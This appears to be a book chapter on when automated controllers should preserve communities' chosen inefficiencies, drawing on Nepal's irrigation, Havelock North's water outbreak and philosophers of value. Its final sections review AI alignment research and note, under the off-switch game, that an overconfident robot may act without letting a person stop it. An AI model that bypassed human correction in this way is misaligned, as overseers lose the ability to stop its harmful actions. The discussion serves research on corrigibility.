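Min Kyung Lee and colleagues gave the people affected a more direct role in *WeBuildAI* (2019). They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and sends volunteers to deliver it to other organisations. Somebody has to choose which organisation receives each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer a long drive, but one further away may serve poorer people.

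Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff discussed which factors should matter, such as distance, poverty and how recently an organisation had received food. Each participant then built two models of their own judgement. For the first, they chose between pairs of possible recipients, and software estimated from those choices how much weight they gave each factor. For the second, they wrote a rule that awarded points for each factor. They looked at how both models behaved and picked the one that represented them better.

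When a donation arrives, every model ranks the possible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with a Borda count, which gives more points for a higher place. A staff member sees the organisations with the highest totals and makes the final decision. Suppose four models rank three possible recipients: a nearby pantry, a distant shelter and a community centre in between.

| Model | 2 points | 1 point | 0 points |
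|---|---|---|---|
| Donor | Pantry | Centre | Shelter |
| Volunteer | Pantry | Centre | Shelter |
| Recipient organisation | Shelter | Centre | Pantry |
| Staff | Centre | Shelter | Pantry |

The centre wins with five points, against four for the pantry and three for the shelter, although the pantry has the most first places. The method favours options that nobody ranks last. If the shelter is closed that day, the pantry and the centre tie, even though no model's ranking of the two has changed.

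Participants told the researchers that they were confident in their models and found the process fair. When the team tried the combined system on past donations, it distributed them more equitably than the staff had. Building the models also showed the charity inconsistencies in how its staff made decisions.

Participants influenced both the objective and its weights, which goes well beyond consultation. Someone still has to decide how many votes each group gets, and a test on past donations cannot show whether people would update their models as their views changed. If they didn't, a model's votes might reflect an opinion its owner has dropped. The later school projects used simpler methods, setting weights by survey or letting officials compare finished timetables, and did not ask each person to build a model.

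### Farmers who run their own canals

Longer experience comes from Nepal, where many farmers run entire irrigation systems, including the rules, repairs and fines, while a government agency runs others. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009, spent years comparing the two kinds of system with Wai Fung Lam and other colleagues. Her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, gives figures on the physical condition of 229 systems.

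| Condition | Run by farmers (181) | Run by the agency (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 18% | 8% |
| Moderately good | 67% | 46% |
| Poor | 14% | 46% |

The farmers' systems also tended to be better at getting water to the fields at the far end of the canal. This surprised many engineers, because the agency's systems often had more modern equipment.

The difference may not be due to who was in charge. Agencies tend to build larger systems, which are harder to run, while farmers' systems are often small and in the hills. There may also be survivorship bias, because a farmers' system that fails may drop out of the sample, while an agency can keep a failing one open with public money. Lam's *Governing Irrigation Systems in Nepal* (1998) controlled for physical differences between systems and still found that farmers' systems performed better. But these controls don't account for trust, and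 farmers who already trust each other are more likely both to start a system and to maintain it.

Lam and Ostrom came closer to a test in a 2010 article about 19 irrigation systems in the Nepalese hills. A project begun in the 1980s had paid for improvements and given farmers a say in what to build. Most systems improved at first, but many did not keep their gains. Those that did tended to have farmers who continued to organise repairs and enforce their own rules. The study can't isolate the effect of participation, because all 19 systems received help and there was no random assignment. It does suggest that the benefits of a say in the design won't last unless people also keep a role in operation and review.

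Farmers have an advantage over city residents here because anyone on the bank can see whether water is reaching the last field, while a pedestrian can't see how a signal controller weighs her time.

### A register, a panel and a pause

Mushkani proposes a way to make such choices visible in cities that use AI to score streets or generate images of planned ones. A city would keep a public register of the values a system is supposed to serve and label each one "benchmarkable" if people agree on a standard for it, "contested" if they don't, or out of scope if the data cannot capture it. The city could use an average score for a benchmarkable value. For a contested one, it would have to report different groups' views separately.

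Safety shows why the categories are useful. When Mushkani's team asked an image generator for safe public spaces, it sometimes added police, whose presence means different things to groups they treat differently. A register for a traffic controller might list the time a slow walker needs to cross as benchmarkable and the value of quiet on a side street as contested. Harassment would be out of scope for both systems, since it rarely appears in street photographs and vehicle counts don't record it.

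Standing panels of residents would update the register and log disagreements they could not resolve. The proposal includes five checkpoints, from the first authorisation to renewal, each with required documents and reasons to pause. A cluster of complaints from one neighbourhood could trigger a pause, after which the city might return to an earlier version of the system. Contracts would have to let the city audit the software, because a panel can't review what the supplier keeps secret.

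The panels could recommend a pause but not order one, and committees of the city council would authorise changes to what a system may do. This is closer to consultation than to a shared decision unless the council commits to act on the panels' recommendations, or at least to answer them publicly by a deadline. A city would also have to say in advance what happens during a pause. It cannot switch off its traffic signals, so it would need an older timing plan ready to run.

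Only part of this has been tried. In Montréal, residents chose criteria, rated streets, discussed their ratings and compared images. The register, standing panels, contract terms and power to pause exist only as templates, which Mushkani illustrates with a hypothetical street redesign. The Montréal work also shows how easily disagreement in residents' answers can be lost when a model is trained. The training method required a winner for each pair of images, so the team left out neutral answers and settled the rest by majority vote.

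### Objections to participatory design

Critics often complain that participation comes too late. Mushkani cites reviews of AI projects in which the public joined after officials had chosen the objective, the supplier and the measure of success. A panel that could reject a project before anyone signs a contract would help. But Boston consulted people about its aims early and still failed, so residents also need to see what their aims lead to and then have a chance to change them.

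Participation also takes work, which organisers often expect people to do unpaid, and this excludes anyone who can't spare the time. The Montréal project paid its participants. Paying a panel of 20 people $30 an hour for six three-hour meetings would cost $10,800 a year, far less than the $18 million at stake in Boston. Unpaid work can be fair, though, as the Balinese farmers' shared weir repairs showed.

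Well-organised groups may dominate whatever process a city sets up. Suppose 600 of a district's 1,000 families are poor, and 10 per cent of them answer a survey while 30 per cent of the other 400 do. The better-off 40 per cent would then send in two-thirds of the replies. Boston weighted its results by each school's enrolment, which corrects for schools where few people reply but not for families within a school who don't reply. Choosing panel members at random and paying them would do more to correct the imbalance. Members who serve for years may still become insiders, and Mushkani leaves open whether panels would stay representative.

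Slowness matters more when the present arrangement is harming someone. Each year Boston spent on discussion meant another year of early mornings for its teenagers. The district could have reduced that harm by moving a few high schools to later start times first and consulting elementary school families before changing their schedules, though this would have required more buses. Acting quickly did not help the teenagers either, because protests stopped the whole timetable.

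Finally, residents may lack the expertise to design a controller, but they can say which consequences they would accept once engineers have worked out what each timetable would do. Some technical choices, however, also decide who bears the burden. For example, the choice between penalising the minutes of change and penalising their square determines whether one school moves by more than two hours or nine schools move by a quarter of an hour each. An engineer can put that choice to parents by showing them the two timetables.

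## Arguments for and against preserving a chosen inefficiency

Once residents have seen what each plan would do and picked one that scores worse, somebody has to decide whether the controller must follow their choice. The case for following it has four premises:

1. A community may settle trade-offs within its own affairs.
2. It settled this one deliberately.
3. The costs fall mainly on the people who chose it.
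4. Whoever runs the controller has no better authority to decide.

If all four hold, the controller should treat the difference as a constraint, however much the score suffers.

An engineer might prefer to give the choice a weight in the controller's objective instead of making it a constraint. If the vote for the care-home pause became a weight on walkers' time, the controller could keep the pause at noon and drop it at rush hour, when it delays the most cars. But residents knew how the pause would affect the rush-hour drive when they voted for it, and a weight lets the controller override their decision whenever traffic changes. A constraint is cruder, since it may stop traffic at three in the morning when nobody is waiting to cross. The town can fix that itself by asking for enough time for a slow walker to cross instead of a fixed ten seconds.

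Any of the premises can fail while the others hold. Leonia's council probably chose its road closures deliberately, but commuters and neighbouring towns bore much of the burden, and the state had legal power over the roads. If a practice serves a hidden function, that is a reason to keep it whether or not these premises hold.

### What a uniform setting costs

In *Fiscal Federalism* (1972), the economist Wallace Oates gave a precise version of the case for local choice, which he called the decentralisation theorem. Suppose a service costs no more to provide locally than centrally, and each town's service affects nobody outside that town. Then giving each town its own best level is at least as good as giving every town the same level, and it is better if the towns want different things.

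The core of the proof takes a few lines. Let the service be extra crossing time at a signal. Each added second helps walkers less than the one before and annoys drivers more, so the net benefit of one more second falls steadily, by an amount b. At the town's preferred level it is zero, and at a distance of d seconds from that level it has a size of bd. The town's total loss is the area of a triangle with base d and height bd:

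loss = ½ × d × bd = bd²/2

Suppose one town prefers 4 extra seconds and another prefers 8, and b is 2, with losses in thousands of dollars a year. A uniform setting of 6 is two seconds from each town's preferred level, so each loses 2 × 2²/2 = 4. Together they lose $8,000 a year, and nobody gains. Any other uniform setting is worse. At 5 seconds, for instance, one town loses $1,000 and the other $9,000, for a total of $10,000. With many towns, the average loss under the best uniform setting is b/2 times the variance of their preferred levels, so the value of local choice increases with that variance.

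Critics of Oates asked why a central government would have to treat every town alike. Software strengthens this objection, because an agency can program 4 seconds in one town and 8 in the other at almost no extra expense. But the agency still has to know the right setting for each town. In this example, an error of two seconds leaves a town as badly off as the uniform setting did, and a bigger error leaves it worse off. The theorem therefore supports using the setting the town chooses, but it doesn't show that the town should run the equipment.

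The theorem also doesn't explain why choice should stop at the town. Streets differ within a town, and households differ within a street, so the same formula would favour ever smaller units. But a crossing can have only one setting at a time, so some of its users will lose out. Oates treats local choice only as a way to reach the right settings. Many people also believe that a town is entitled to run its own affairs a little badly, as an adult is. The comparison is imperfect, because when a town chooses badly, some of the harm falls on residents who voted the other way.

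A spillover can reverse Oates's result. Suppose each extra second in either town costs people passing through $6,000 a year. The table gives the yearly losses in thousands of dollars.

| Rule | Extra seconds | Loss to the towns | Loss to outsiders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each town chooses freely | 4 and 8 | 0 | 72 | 72 |
| Uniform, ignoring outsiders | 6 and 6 | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Uniform, counting outsiders | 3 and 3 | 26 | 36 | 62 |
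| Each town chooses and pays for the harm | 1 and 5 | 18 | 36 | 54 |

A uniform setting of 3 seconds now beats free local choice by $10,000, although neither town wants it. But a central agency that ignores outsiders does worse than the towns would on their own. The best rule in the table keeps local choice and charges each town $6,000 for every extra second. Each town then stops three seconds short of its preferred level, where one more second would be worth less to it than the charge. (The payment itself is not a loss, because somebody receives it.)

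Local choice can be justified even when it has a small effect on outsiders. If any such effect were enough to override a town's choice, no town could decide anything about a road. With these numbers, letting each town choose is still better than the best uniform setting as long as each second costs outsiders less than $4,000, and that threshold rises as the towns' preferences move further apart. So the costs only need to fall mainly on the people who chose, not entirely on them.

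### Keeping what already exists

Oates's towns care only about the level of service, and they would accept a better setting as soon as someone found one. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen thought people often have good reason to refuse such a swap. In his essay *Rescuing Conservatism*, he defended a bias towards existing valuable things, even when something rather better could replace them.

Cohen's argument depends on the difference between a valuable thing and the amount of value in it. Someone who would swap a painting for any slightly better one cares about how much beauty the world contains, but not about that painting. Valuing the painting partly means wanting it to survive. Cohen objected that people who maximise value treat valuable things as containers, to be thrown away when a fuller one comes along. He added that people also value things because of their own history with them,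 as he valued an old pencil eraser, without thinking that anyone else should.

Cohen accepted limits to this bias. A large enough improvement can outweigh it, and it gives no reason to conserve an injustice.

Cohen's defence applies poorly to ten seconds of green light, which matter because they get people across the road. If something else did that better, few people would miss them. The defence applies better to a planting calendar that honours a goddess, or to a neighbourhood's practice of keeping its streets free of cars on the Sabbath. When West Sumatran farmers replace their dividing log with an exact copy in front of the elders, they preserve the rule and the ceremony more than the wood. Cohen's defence also applies to things nobody voted for, such as the quiet of a hillside street. It can show that a community would lose something, but not that the community had the right to decide.

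People may also be attached to an existing setting only out of habit. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way to detect status quo bias, the tendency to prefer a state of affairs just because it is the present one. If people think that reducing some quantity would make things worse, the test is to ask them whether increasing it would too. If they say yes, they are claiming that the present level is about the best possible. Unless they can explain why, there is reason to suspect bias.

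Suppose a town objects to changing the care-home pause from ten seconds to either five or fifteen, and can explain why. The road is 14 metres wide, and the standard timing allows 10 seconds to cross it, assuming a walking speed of 1.4 metres a second. The slowest regular walker manages 0.7 metres a second, so she needs 20 seconds. A five-second pause would leave her in the road, and a fifteen-second pause would hold the traffic after she had crossed. The town that kept its pause for years after the school closed can't give a comparable explanation.

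A canal rule can pass the reversal test without producing the most rice. Three farms that divide water 5:3:2, in proportion to their land, may oppose shifting water either upstream or downstream. They can explain that everyone can check a share based on land, while they would have to renegotiate any other division each season. They may also have chosen their crops to suit the rule, and Bostrom and Ord accept the cost of switching as a legitimate reason to keep an existing arrangement.

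For harder cases they offer a double reversal test. Imagine that a fault is about to lengthen the pause from ten seconds to fifteen, and an engineer keeps it at ten by fitting a part that takes five seconds off. A year later the fault clears. The pause will now fall to five seconds unless somebody removes the part, and removing it costs nothing. If the town would happily leave the part in, it did not need the ten-second pause.

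Cohen could fail these tests without contradicting himself. The tests identify people who say a change would make things worse but can't explain how, whereas Cohen's conservative admits the replacement would be better and still wants to keep the old thing. The tests still help establish which claim a town is making. If it is making Cohen's, it should be able to name the valuable thing that would disappear, and "we have always had ten seconds" does not do that. If the town's answer is poor, the engineer has reason to ask it to vote again but no right to decide for it.

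### Havelock North's untreated water

A town can also be sincerely attached to a practice but wrong about what it does. Until August 2016, Havelock North, a New Zealand town of about 14,000 people, drank untreated water from an aquifer. A public-health regulator trying to minimize illness would see the lack of treatment as an inefficiency. The district council didn't treat the water because it believed a layer of impermeable ground kept contamination out.

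The Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry's *Section One* describes what very probably happened. Heavy rain flooded sheep paddocks and washed faeces into a pond about 90 metres from one of the town's bores. On 5 and 6 August, water from the pond entered the aquifer, and the pump drew it into the pipes. *Never had anything like it* (Hall, 2026) recounts that people who fell ill then drank more tap water to avoid dehydration, which meant they swallowed more of the bacteria.

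The inquiry estimated that 5,500 residents caught campylobacteriosis, a bacterial infection of the gut. About 45 went to hospital, and the outbreak may have contributed to three deaths. A later study, *A large scale waterborne Campylobacteriosis outbreak, Havelock North, New Zealand*, raised the estimate to between 6,260 and 8,320 cases and at least four deaths. Three people developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. In a telephone survey 50 days after the outbreak, 35 per cent of those who had drunk unboiled tap water reported diarrhoea, compared with 3 per cent of those who had not (Gilpin, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Insights into a large waterborne Campylobacter outbreak from a cross-sectional telephone survey*).

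Nobody had knowingly accepted the risk, so this was not a chosen difference. The council could have known about the risk, because the town had an outbreak of the same disease in July 1998. An investigator then named two of the same group of bores as a possible source and doubted that the aquifer was sealed. "Memory of the earlier outbreak simply faded," the inquiry wrote. It also blamed the regional council for neglecting the aquifer, the official assessors for being too lenient, and a consultancy for failing to check the bores competently. Havelock North is therefore mainly a case of negligence.

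Other places came closer to a real choice, because they kept or defended untreated water after 2016. Christchurch told the inquiry that it understood the added risk of doing without chlorine and would rely on frequent testing. In Napier, a few miles from Havelock North, one politician called chlorination a "travesty", though the city had found the faecal bacterium *E. coli* in its water five times in 2017. 1News reports that only 28.8 per cent of respondents in a later survey there agreed that chlorination had been a necessary reaction to the outbreak.

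The clearest case is Murupara, a small North Island town. Health officials advised treating its water, at an estimated cost of $825,000 for the full set of protections. About 100 residents came to a public forum, and the chair of the Whakatāne District Council committee described them as unanimously against chlorine. They regarded the water as a taonga (Māori for treasure), and the town's doctor said he had seen no illness from it in 25 years. The committee "felt obliged to respect the town's wishes" and left the water untreated, but agreed to fit devices to stop dirty water flowing back into the pipes. Residents knew the alternative and the official advice, and an elected body acted for them. Cohen's defence also fits Murupara far better than it fits a traffic signal, because people there valued that particular water.

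The second report of the Havelock North Drinking Water Inquiry nevertheless rejected the idea that communities should decide democratically whether to treat their water, concluding that "personal preference and choice should not be decisive". A clean record, like the Murupara doctor's 25 years, is weak evidence of safety, because a flood or an earthquake can change an aquifer suddenly. Testing does not replace treatment either. An *E. coli* test takes at least 24 hours, so people have drunk the water before the result arrives, and the international experts said that such testing had never prevented an outbreak. The inquiry found no credible evidence that chlorination harms anyone. It recommended that the law require treatment everywhere, with rare exemptions for suppliers that could prove their water was safe and would stay safe.

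The economic case for stricter standards was less clear-cut than the inquiry's tone suggests. The inquiry cites a 2010 analysis of bringing all but the smallest supplies up to the national standard. On low estimates of illness, the benefits over 40 years were $497 million and the costs $498 million. On higher estimates, the benefits were $949 million and the costs $450 million. Neither calculation included pain and suffering, and the Havelock North outbreak alone cost at least $21 million.

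Parliament followed much of this advice in 2021. Piped supplies must now carry a residual disinfectant, normally chlorine, that keeps working inside the pipes, unless the regulator grants an exemption. New Zealand Legislation's *Water Services Act 2021* (2021), as amended in August 2025, lists the acceptable purposes for an exemption: compliance is impracticable, inefficient, unduly costly or unduly burdensome, or the exemption is minor or technical. A community's dislike of chlorine is not on the list. The regulator must also be satisfied that the exemption fits the Act's main purpose, safe water, and must publish its reasons. An exemption can last up to 15 years.

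By about August 2025, New Zealand's water regulator, Taumata Arowai, listed only one exemption from chlorinating drinking water in its *Ngā wāteatanga, Exemptions*. It was for Rakaia Huts, a settlement of 331 people. The regulator refused the Selwyn council's first application and explained what was wrong, then approved a revised one. The exemption came with conditions, including a programme for fitting smart meters to every home, according to Taumata Arowai's *Rakaia Huts Residual Disinfection Exemption 2024* (2024).

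Christchurch started with the zone it thought most likely to qualify, and the regulator refused in November 2023. Christchurch City Council (2023) reports that the regulator then proposed joint research into whether the city's deep aquifers contain microbes that chlorine kills slowly. This is better than a flat refusal because the city learns what evidence might change the decision.

### Who should pay for a costly preference

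Exemptions cost money, and neighbours may reasonably ask why they should contribute. In a 1981 essay on equality, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined a man called Louis who deliberately acquires refined tastes and then finds ordinary pleasures disappointing. A society that tried to make everyone equally satisfied would have to give Louis more than other people, which Dworkin thought unfair to them. He proposed that people start with equal shares of resources and pay for what they want out of their own share, at prices that reflect what others give up.

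Cohen replied in 1989 that people rarely choose their tastes, and hardly ever choose what those tastes cost. In his example, Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul loves photography, which is expensive, and cannot make himself enjoy fishing. If Paul could not have avoided his taste and cannot now lose it, Cohen thought, the expense is bad luck, and people who care about equality should help him. Dworkin objected that people don't see the tastes they identify with as bad luck. Cohen answered that Paul can be glad to love photography and still be unlucky that it is expensive.

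The cost of avoiding chlorine in New Zealand depends on luck. A repost on Neighbourly quotes an early estimate of up to $100 million to make six urban supplies in the Waimakariri district eligible for a chlorine exemption. Selwyn gave up on its wider plans after finding that removal would be expensive and that supplies would still need chlorine intermittently, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Chance to remove chlorine goes down the drain*. A town with newer pipes could satisfy the same preference for unchlorinated water cheaply.

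One example is Haast, a remote township of about 80 people on the South Island's west coast. RNZ's *Remote Haast township challenges need for chlorination* (2025) puts the application fee at about $6,000, or $100 for each of its roughly 60 households. The mayor, Helen Lash, said the district's ratepayers should not have to pay it. Dworkin would agree with her. Cohen could point out that Haast's residents already liked their water and had not set out to develop a refined taste. Keeping that water became expensive when Parliament changed the law after an outbreak elsewhere.

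Dworkin's rule is easier for a public agency to apply, because the agency can calculate a fee but can't find out which tastes people could have avoided. But the rule works only if towns begin with roughly fair shares. If the town that wanted 8 extra seconds at its crossing were rich enough to pay twice as much for everything, the $6,000 charge would make it give up one and a half seconds instead of three. A flat charge makes poor towns give up more of what they chose than rich towns, so an agency that charges should take a town's means into account.

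Some chosen inefficiencies meet a need rather than a taste. A care-home resident who walks at half the usual speed needs more time to cross the road, and she should not have to compensate drivers for the delay. Dworkin himself treated disability separately from expensive tastes.

Paying for a choice does not always settle whether to preserve it, either. Residents of Hawea, in the Queenstown Lakes district, had paid for ultraviolet treatment three decades earlier to avoid chlorine, but the council voted to chlorinate their water anyway, according to Crux's *Chlorinating water*. Ultraviolet light kills microbes as the water passes the lamp, but not those that get in later through a cracked pipe. Hawea's residents had paid for their choice, but anyone who drank the tap water still shared the remaining risk. Money was hardly the issue in Murupara, where leaving the water alone was the cheaper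 option. Similarly, a charge on a town's crossing does not help delayed drivers unless they receive the money or benefit from how the agency spends it.

### Preferences that people have adapted

A community may sincerely want something only because it has given up on the alternative. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive. The title refers to the fable of the fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. People form adaptive preferences without noticing, as they stop wanting what they cannot have, so satisfying such preferences is a poor measure of how well off people are. Elster did not object to people deliberately training themselves to want less. He also suggested checking whether the alternative was available. If the fox could have had the grapes but turned them down, it did not reject them because they were out of reach.

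Care-home residents who say they no longer care about going out may have stopped wanting to because they couldn't. If the signal has never given them time to cross, a survey that finds them content with a short green light is weak evidence that they would choose it. By contrast, people who vote for a road closure after living with and without it have experienced both options.

An official could use this objection to dismiss any inconvenient answer as adapted. The philosopher Uma Narayan argued that many women who follow restrictive customs strike a deliberate bargain under pressure and know what they are giving up, so it is wrong to treat them as dupes. Even if a preference is adapted, an engineer does not necessarily know what people would want otherwise. Suspecting that a preference is adapted is a reason to make the alternative available and ask again, for example after a month with a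 longer green light, but it does not justify replacing people's answer with a guess.

Adaptation can also explain why people accept either kind of water. The inquiry expected people to get used to chlorine quickly, partly because many know it only from emergencies, when suppliers use much higher doses. Queenstown and Wanaka have had chlorine in their water since the 1980s. People in Haast may like untreated water, and people in Queenstown may tolerate chlorine, because that is what they are used to, so neither habit shows which water is better. If people get used to chlorine, complaints will stop, but complaints also stop after bad changes. The risk of infection was the inquiry's stronger argument.

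### Where local choice gives way

That risk affects whether the controller or the town has the better claim to decide. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on the reasons they already have better than their own judgement would. He added that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. Everyone in Murupara had a reason to avoid infection, and the experts understood aquifers better than the residents, who could not taste campylobacter in their water. Deciding how quiet a street should be is different, because a traffic agency knows more than residents about the delay a closure will cause, but not about what the quiet is worth to them.

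Officials can claim expertise they lack, as Bali's planners did when they dismissed the temple calendar. In Napier, a resident commissioned the laboratory tests that found high levels of manganese in the city's discoloured tap water. The council had not addressed the problem before, and it changed its advice soon afterwards. An agency that overrules a town on safety grounds should therefore publish its evidence and let outsiders check it.

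Overriding a local choice for safety should also require evidence that the danger is serious, because almost any setting affects safety a little. A longer red light may tempt a few drivers to run it, and a closed street may slow an ambulance. If such effects were enough, the controller could override almost any local choice. Untreated water is an unusually strong case for intervention because it can kill, people cannot detect the danger until they are ill, and chlorine is fairly cheap. An extra minute in the car is far less serious. Safety can also count in favour of a chosen inefficiency, since a controller that shortens the care-home pause puts frail people at risk.

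Some of those at risk cannot consent. Babies in Murupara could not take part in the forum, and patients with weak immune systems may not have known they had reason to attend. The case for compulsory water treatment is stronger than the inquiry's comparison to seat belts suggests, because a driver who refuses a belt mainly endangers himself, while everyone on a water network drinks the same water.

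When a community cannot get everyone's consent, it has a stronger claim to choose the setting under which dissenters can protect themselves easily and safely. People who dislike chlorine can leave a jug of water in the refrigerator overnight, which reduces the taste, according to the inquiry. Without chlorine, people who fear infection have to boil every glass they drink, and visitors may not know that they should. At the crossing, the pause delays drivers by ten seconds, but residents who cannot cross without it would have to stay at home.

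Outsiders had no vote in Havelock North either, and up to 2,230 of the people who fell ill lived outside the area its pipes served. In Haast, visitors signed the petition against chlorine, and the mayor gave that as a reason to doubt that most locals agreed with it. She was right not to count visitors as residents, but a council should still consider the risk that unchlorinated water poses to visitors' health.

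Charging a town for the costs it imposes works less well when the town has chosen to keep outsiders out. On Sulawesi, Balinese farmers shut their Toraja neighbours out of a water users' association. A payment might have replaced some of the water the Toraja farmers lost, but not their say in running a shared canal. Towns do something similar, though milder, when they reserve a public road for locals. One test of such a rule is whether the town would accept it from its neighbours. If every town between the highway and the bridge closed its side streets to outsiders, as Leonia did, Leonia's residents would have to stay on the main roads once they left town. A speed limit passes this test more easily because it slows residents and outsiders alike.

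Emergencies justify overriding even a choice that meets every other condition, but only for as long as they last. New Zealand's regulator can declare a drinking water emergency if it has reasonable grounds to believe public health is at serious risk. It can then order people to stop whatever is causing the danger, or to use another supply. The declaration must specify the emergency's nature, area and period, and it lapses after 28 days unless further regulations extend it. Xcel customers in Colorado who found their thermostats locked on a hot afternoon had no comparable public notice of how long the lock could last.

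A temporary measure can easily become permanent, because the equipment is already in place and people have stopped complaining. The Queenstown Lakes council first chlorinated Hawea's water as a temporary response to the outbreak, then held a separate vote before making chlorination permanent, rather than letting it continue by default.

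## What a controller should do when it is unsure

An agency can weigh a community's choice against its costs only if it knows there was a choice, but often it has only a probability. Suppose an engineer finds an odd local setting and thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the community chose it. If nobody chose it, removing it saves $100,000 over ten years. If the community did choose it, removing it destroys something worth $300,000 more than the saving. On average, removal loses $20,000 (0.7 × $100,000 − 0.3 × $300,000 = −$20,000), so leaving the setting alone, which is worth $0, is better.

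The engineer can also ask whether anyone chose the setting. If the answer is always right, she removes the setting in the 70 per cent of cases where nobody chose it and keeps it in the rest. That is worth 70 on average, before subtracting the effort of asking.

### When an answer is worth its cost

Let p be the probability that the community chose the setting, and r the probability that the answer is right. Then

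removing without asking = 100 − 400p

following the answer = 100 × r × (1 − p) − 300 × (1 − r) × p

The last column of the table assumes that an answer costs 20 and is right nine times in ten.

| Chance that it was chosen | Remove without asking | Follow an answer that is always right | Right 90% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80 | 95 | 84 | 62 | Remove |
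| 30% | −20 | 70 | 54 | 22 | Ask |
| 50% | −100 | 50 | 30 | −10 | Ask |
| 70% | −180 | 30 | 6 | −42 | Leave alone |

At that price, asking is best when p is between about 11 and 58 per cent. Outside that range, the answer would rarely change the decision. When p is 30 per cent, even a free answer is useless unless it is right more than 56 per cent of the time.

The engineer is least likely to know the $300,000 loss. If the loss were $100,000 and the probability stayed the same, removal would be worth 40 on average, and an engineer who could not ask should go ahead with it. She should therefore try several values for the loss before trusting the result.

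If a community falsely says it chose the setting, the agency misses a gain of 100. The loss is larger, at 300, if a community did choose the setting but never replies and the agency takes silence as permission to change it. An agency that cannot get a reply should usually leave the setting alone until it has tried another way of asking.

### Inferring preferences from the state of the world

Looking at the place itself may take less effort than asking people what they want. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In its example, Alice sends a household robot across a room and forgets to tell it not to break the vase in its path. She has been walking around that room for some time and the vase is still whole, so the robot can infer that she has been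 taking care not to break it.

The algorithm simulates what Alice could have done before the robot arrived and searches for the goals that make the present state most likely. It then adds those goals to the task she gave the robot. It models Alice as choosing almost at random when her options are about equally good, and as nearly always picking the best one when it is much better than the rest.

The tests took place in small grid worlds whose rules the robot knew in advance. The robot walked around the vase. It also picked apples without being told to, because it found two in a basket that had started empty. A simpler robot, which lost points for any change to the room, immediately broke a moving toy train to keep it in place.

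The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken. She would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so the robot had no evidence that she did, and broke it. The algorithm did better when it did not know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes that ran past the vase. The quiet of hillside roads like those in Sherman Oaks was similarly poor evidence of what anyone wanted, because few commuters knew about them. Shah and colleagues point out a related problem with hidden functions: their method would not infer that people want oxygen in the air, because people did not put it there.

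For infrastructure, the greater danger is that the method treats neglect as intent. Suppose each year a town either keeps a signal pause or removes it, and the option it prefers is better by one unit. In a simplified version of the algorithm's model, the town picks its preferred option 73 per cent of the time. The odds that the town likes the pause therefore rise by a factor of 73/27, or about 2.7, each year the pause survives. After eight years, an observer who began with even odds would be 99.97 per cent sure. The observer would be just as sure about the town that forgot its pause when the school closed.

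A model that allows for ignorance would be less confident. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* compared its program's inferences with those of people shown the same behaviour. When the behaviour did not settle what somebody wanted, the program could reproduce the range of explanations that people gave. An engineer would rather have that range than a single confident guess, because she can see from it when to ask.

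*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) models the state of the world and other evidence, such as a person's rewards and punishments, each as a choice from a set of options. This shared mathematical form could help a controller combine a junction's history with a council's reply. The controller would still need a realistic estimate of how often councils forget things.

### Penalising side effects

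A controller could instead avoid large changes without trying to learn what people want. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) describes a way to lower an agent's score when its actions make other states of the world harder to reach than they would have been if it had done nothing. Breaking a vase brings a large penalty because no later action can restore the room with the vase intact.

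Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of extra goals, which need not be the ones people actually have. It loses points whenever an action changes how well it could pursue them, for better or worse:

score = task reward − λ × (change in ability to pursue the extra goals)

The number λ sets how cautious the agent is. The idea is that an action with a large effect on many different goals probably also has a large effect on what people care about. The agent measures an action's effect against doing nothing at that step. If it instead compared the world with one in which it had never acted, it might rescue a vase, collect its reward and then throw the vase away to cancel the side effect of rescuing it.

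In the grid worlds of Shah and colleagues, relative reachability, which penalizes side effects, kept the robot from breaking either the near vase or the distant one. It failed when people wanted a change they had not mentioned. A toy train needed a new battery to keep running, but the method counted using up a battery as a side effect, so the robot let the train stop.

The same weakness appears at a crossing. Removing ten seconds from the signal outside a care home changes the equipment by the same amount as removing ten seconds outside a closed school. Suppose removing either pause improves the controller's objective by 100 and counts as a change of 40, which is multiplied by λ and subtracted from the gain. If λ is 1, the controller gains 60 by removing either pause. If λ is 3, it would lose 20, so it keeps both. No value of λ would make the controller remove the forgotten pause outside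 the school and keep the chosen one outside the care home.

A penalty based on reachability might not protect a signal timing or the residents who rely on it. An engineer can restore the timing in minutes, so the old state stays easy to reach even if a frail resident has stopped going out in the meantime. The penalty suits physical changes better. It would make a controller less likely to replace a village's dividing weir with gates, which is sensible when nobody knows why the weir is there.

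Choosing λ is difficult, and recent work has tried to automate it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the degree of caution while the system runs, with formal guarantees on how often the system will violate a limit. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a violation. An overall rate can also hide who is harmed. A limit of 1 per cent across 5,000 crossings would permit 50 wrongful removals, which could include the crossings outside every care home in the region.

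### Deferring to correction

The controller could also propose a change and let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses this with a mathematical model of one robot and one person. The robot is considering an action but is unsure whether the person would benefit. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off.

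With the numbers above, acting is worth −20 and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 70 if the person always decides correctly, because she blocks the action only when it would do harm. The robot's uncertainty therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch working.

The benefit shrinks as people make more mistakes, as does the value of asking in the table. A confident robot may decide not to wait at all. If it puts the chance of a deliberate choice at 1 per cent, it expects to gain 96 by acting and only about 89 by waiting for a person who is right nine times in ten. But if the true chance is 30 per cent, on average acting will lose 20 and waiting would have gained 54.

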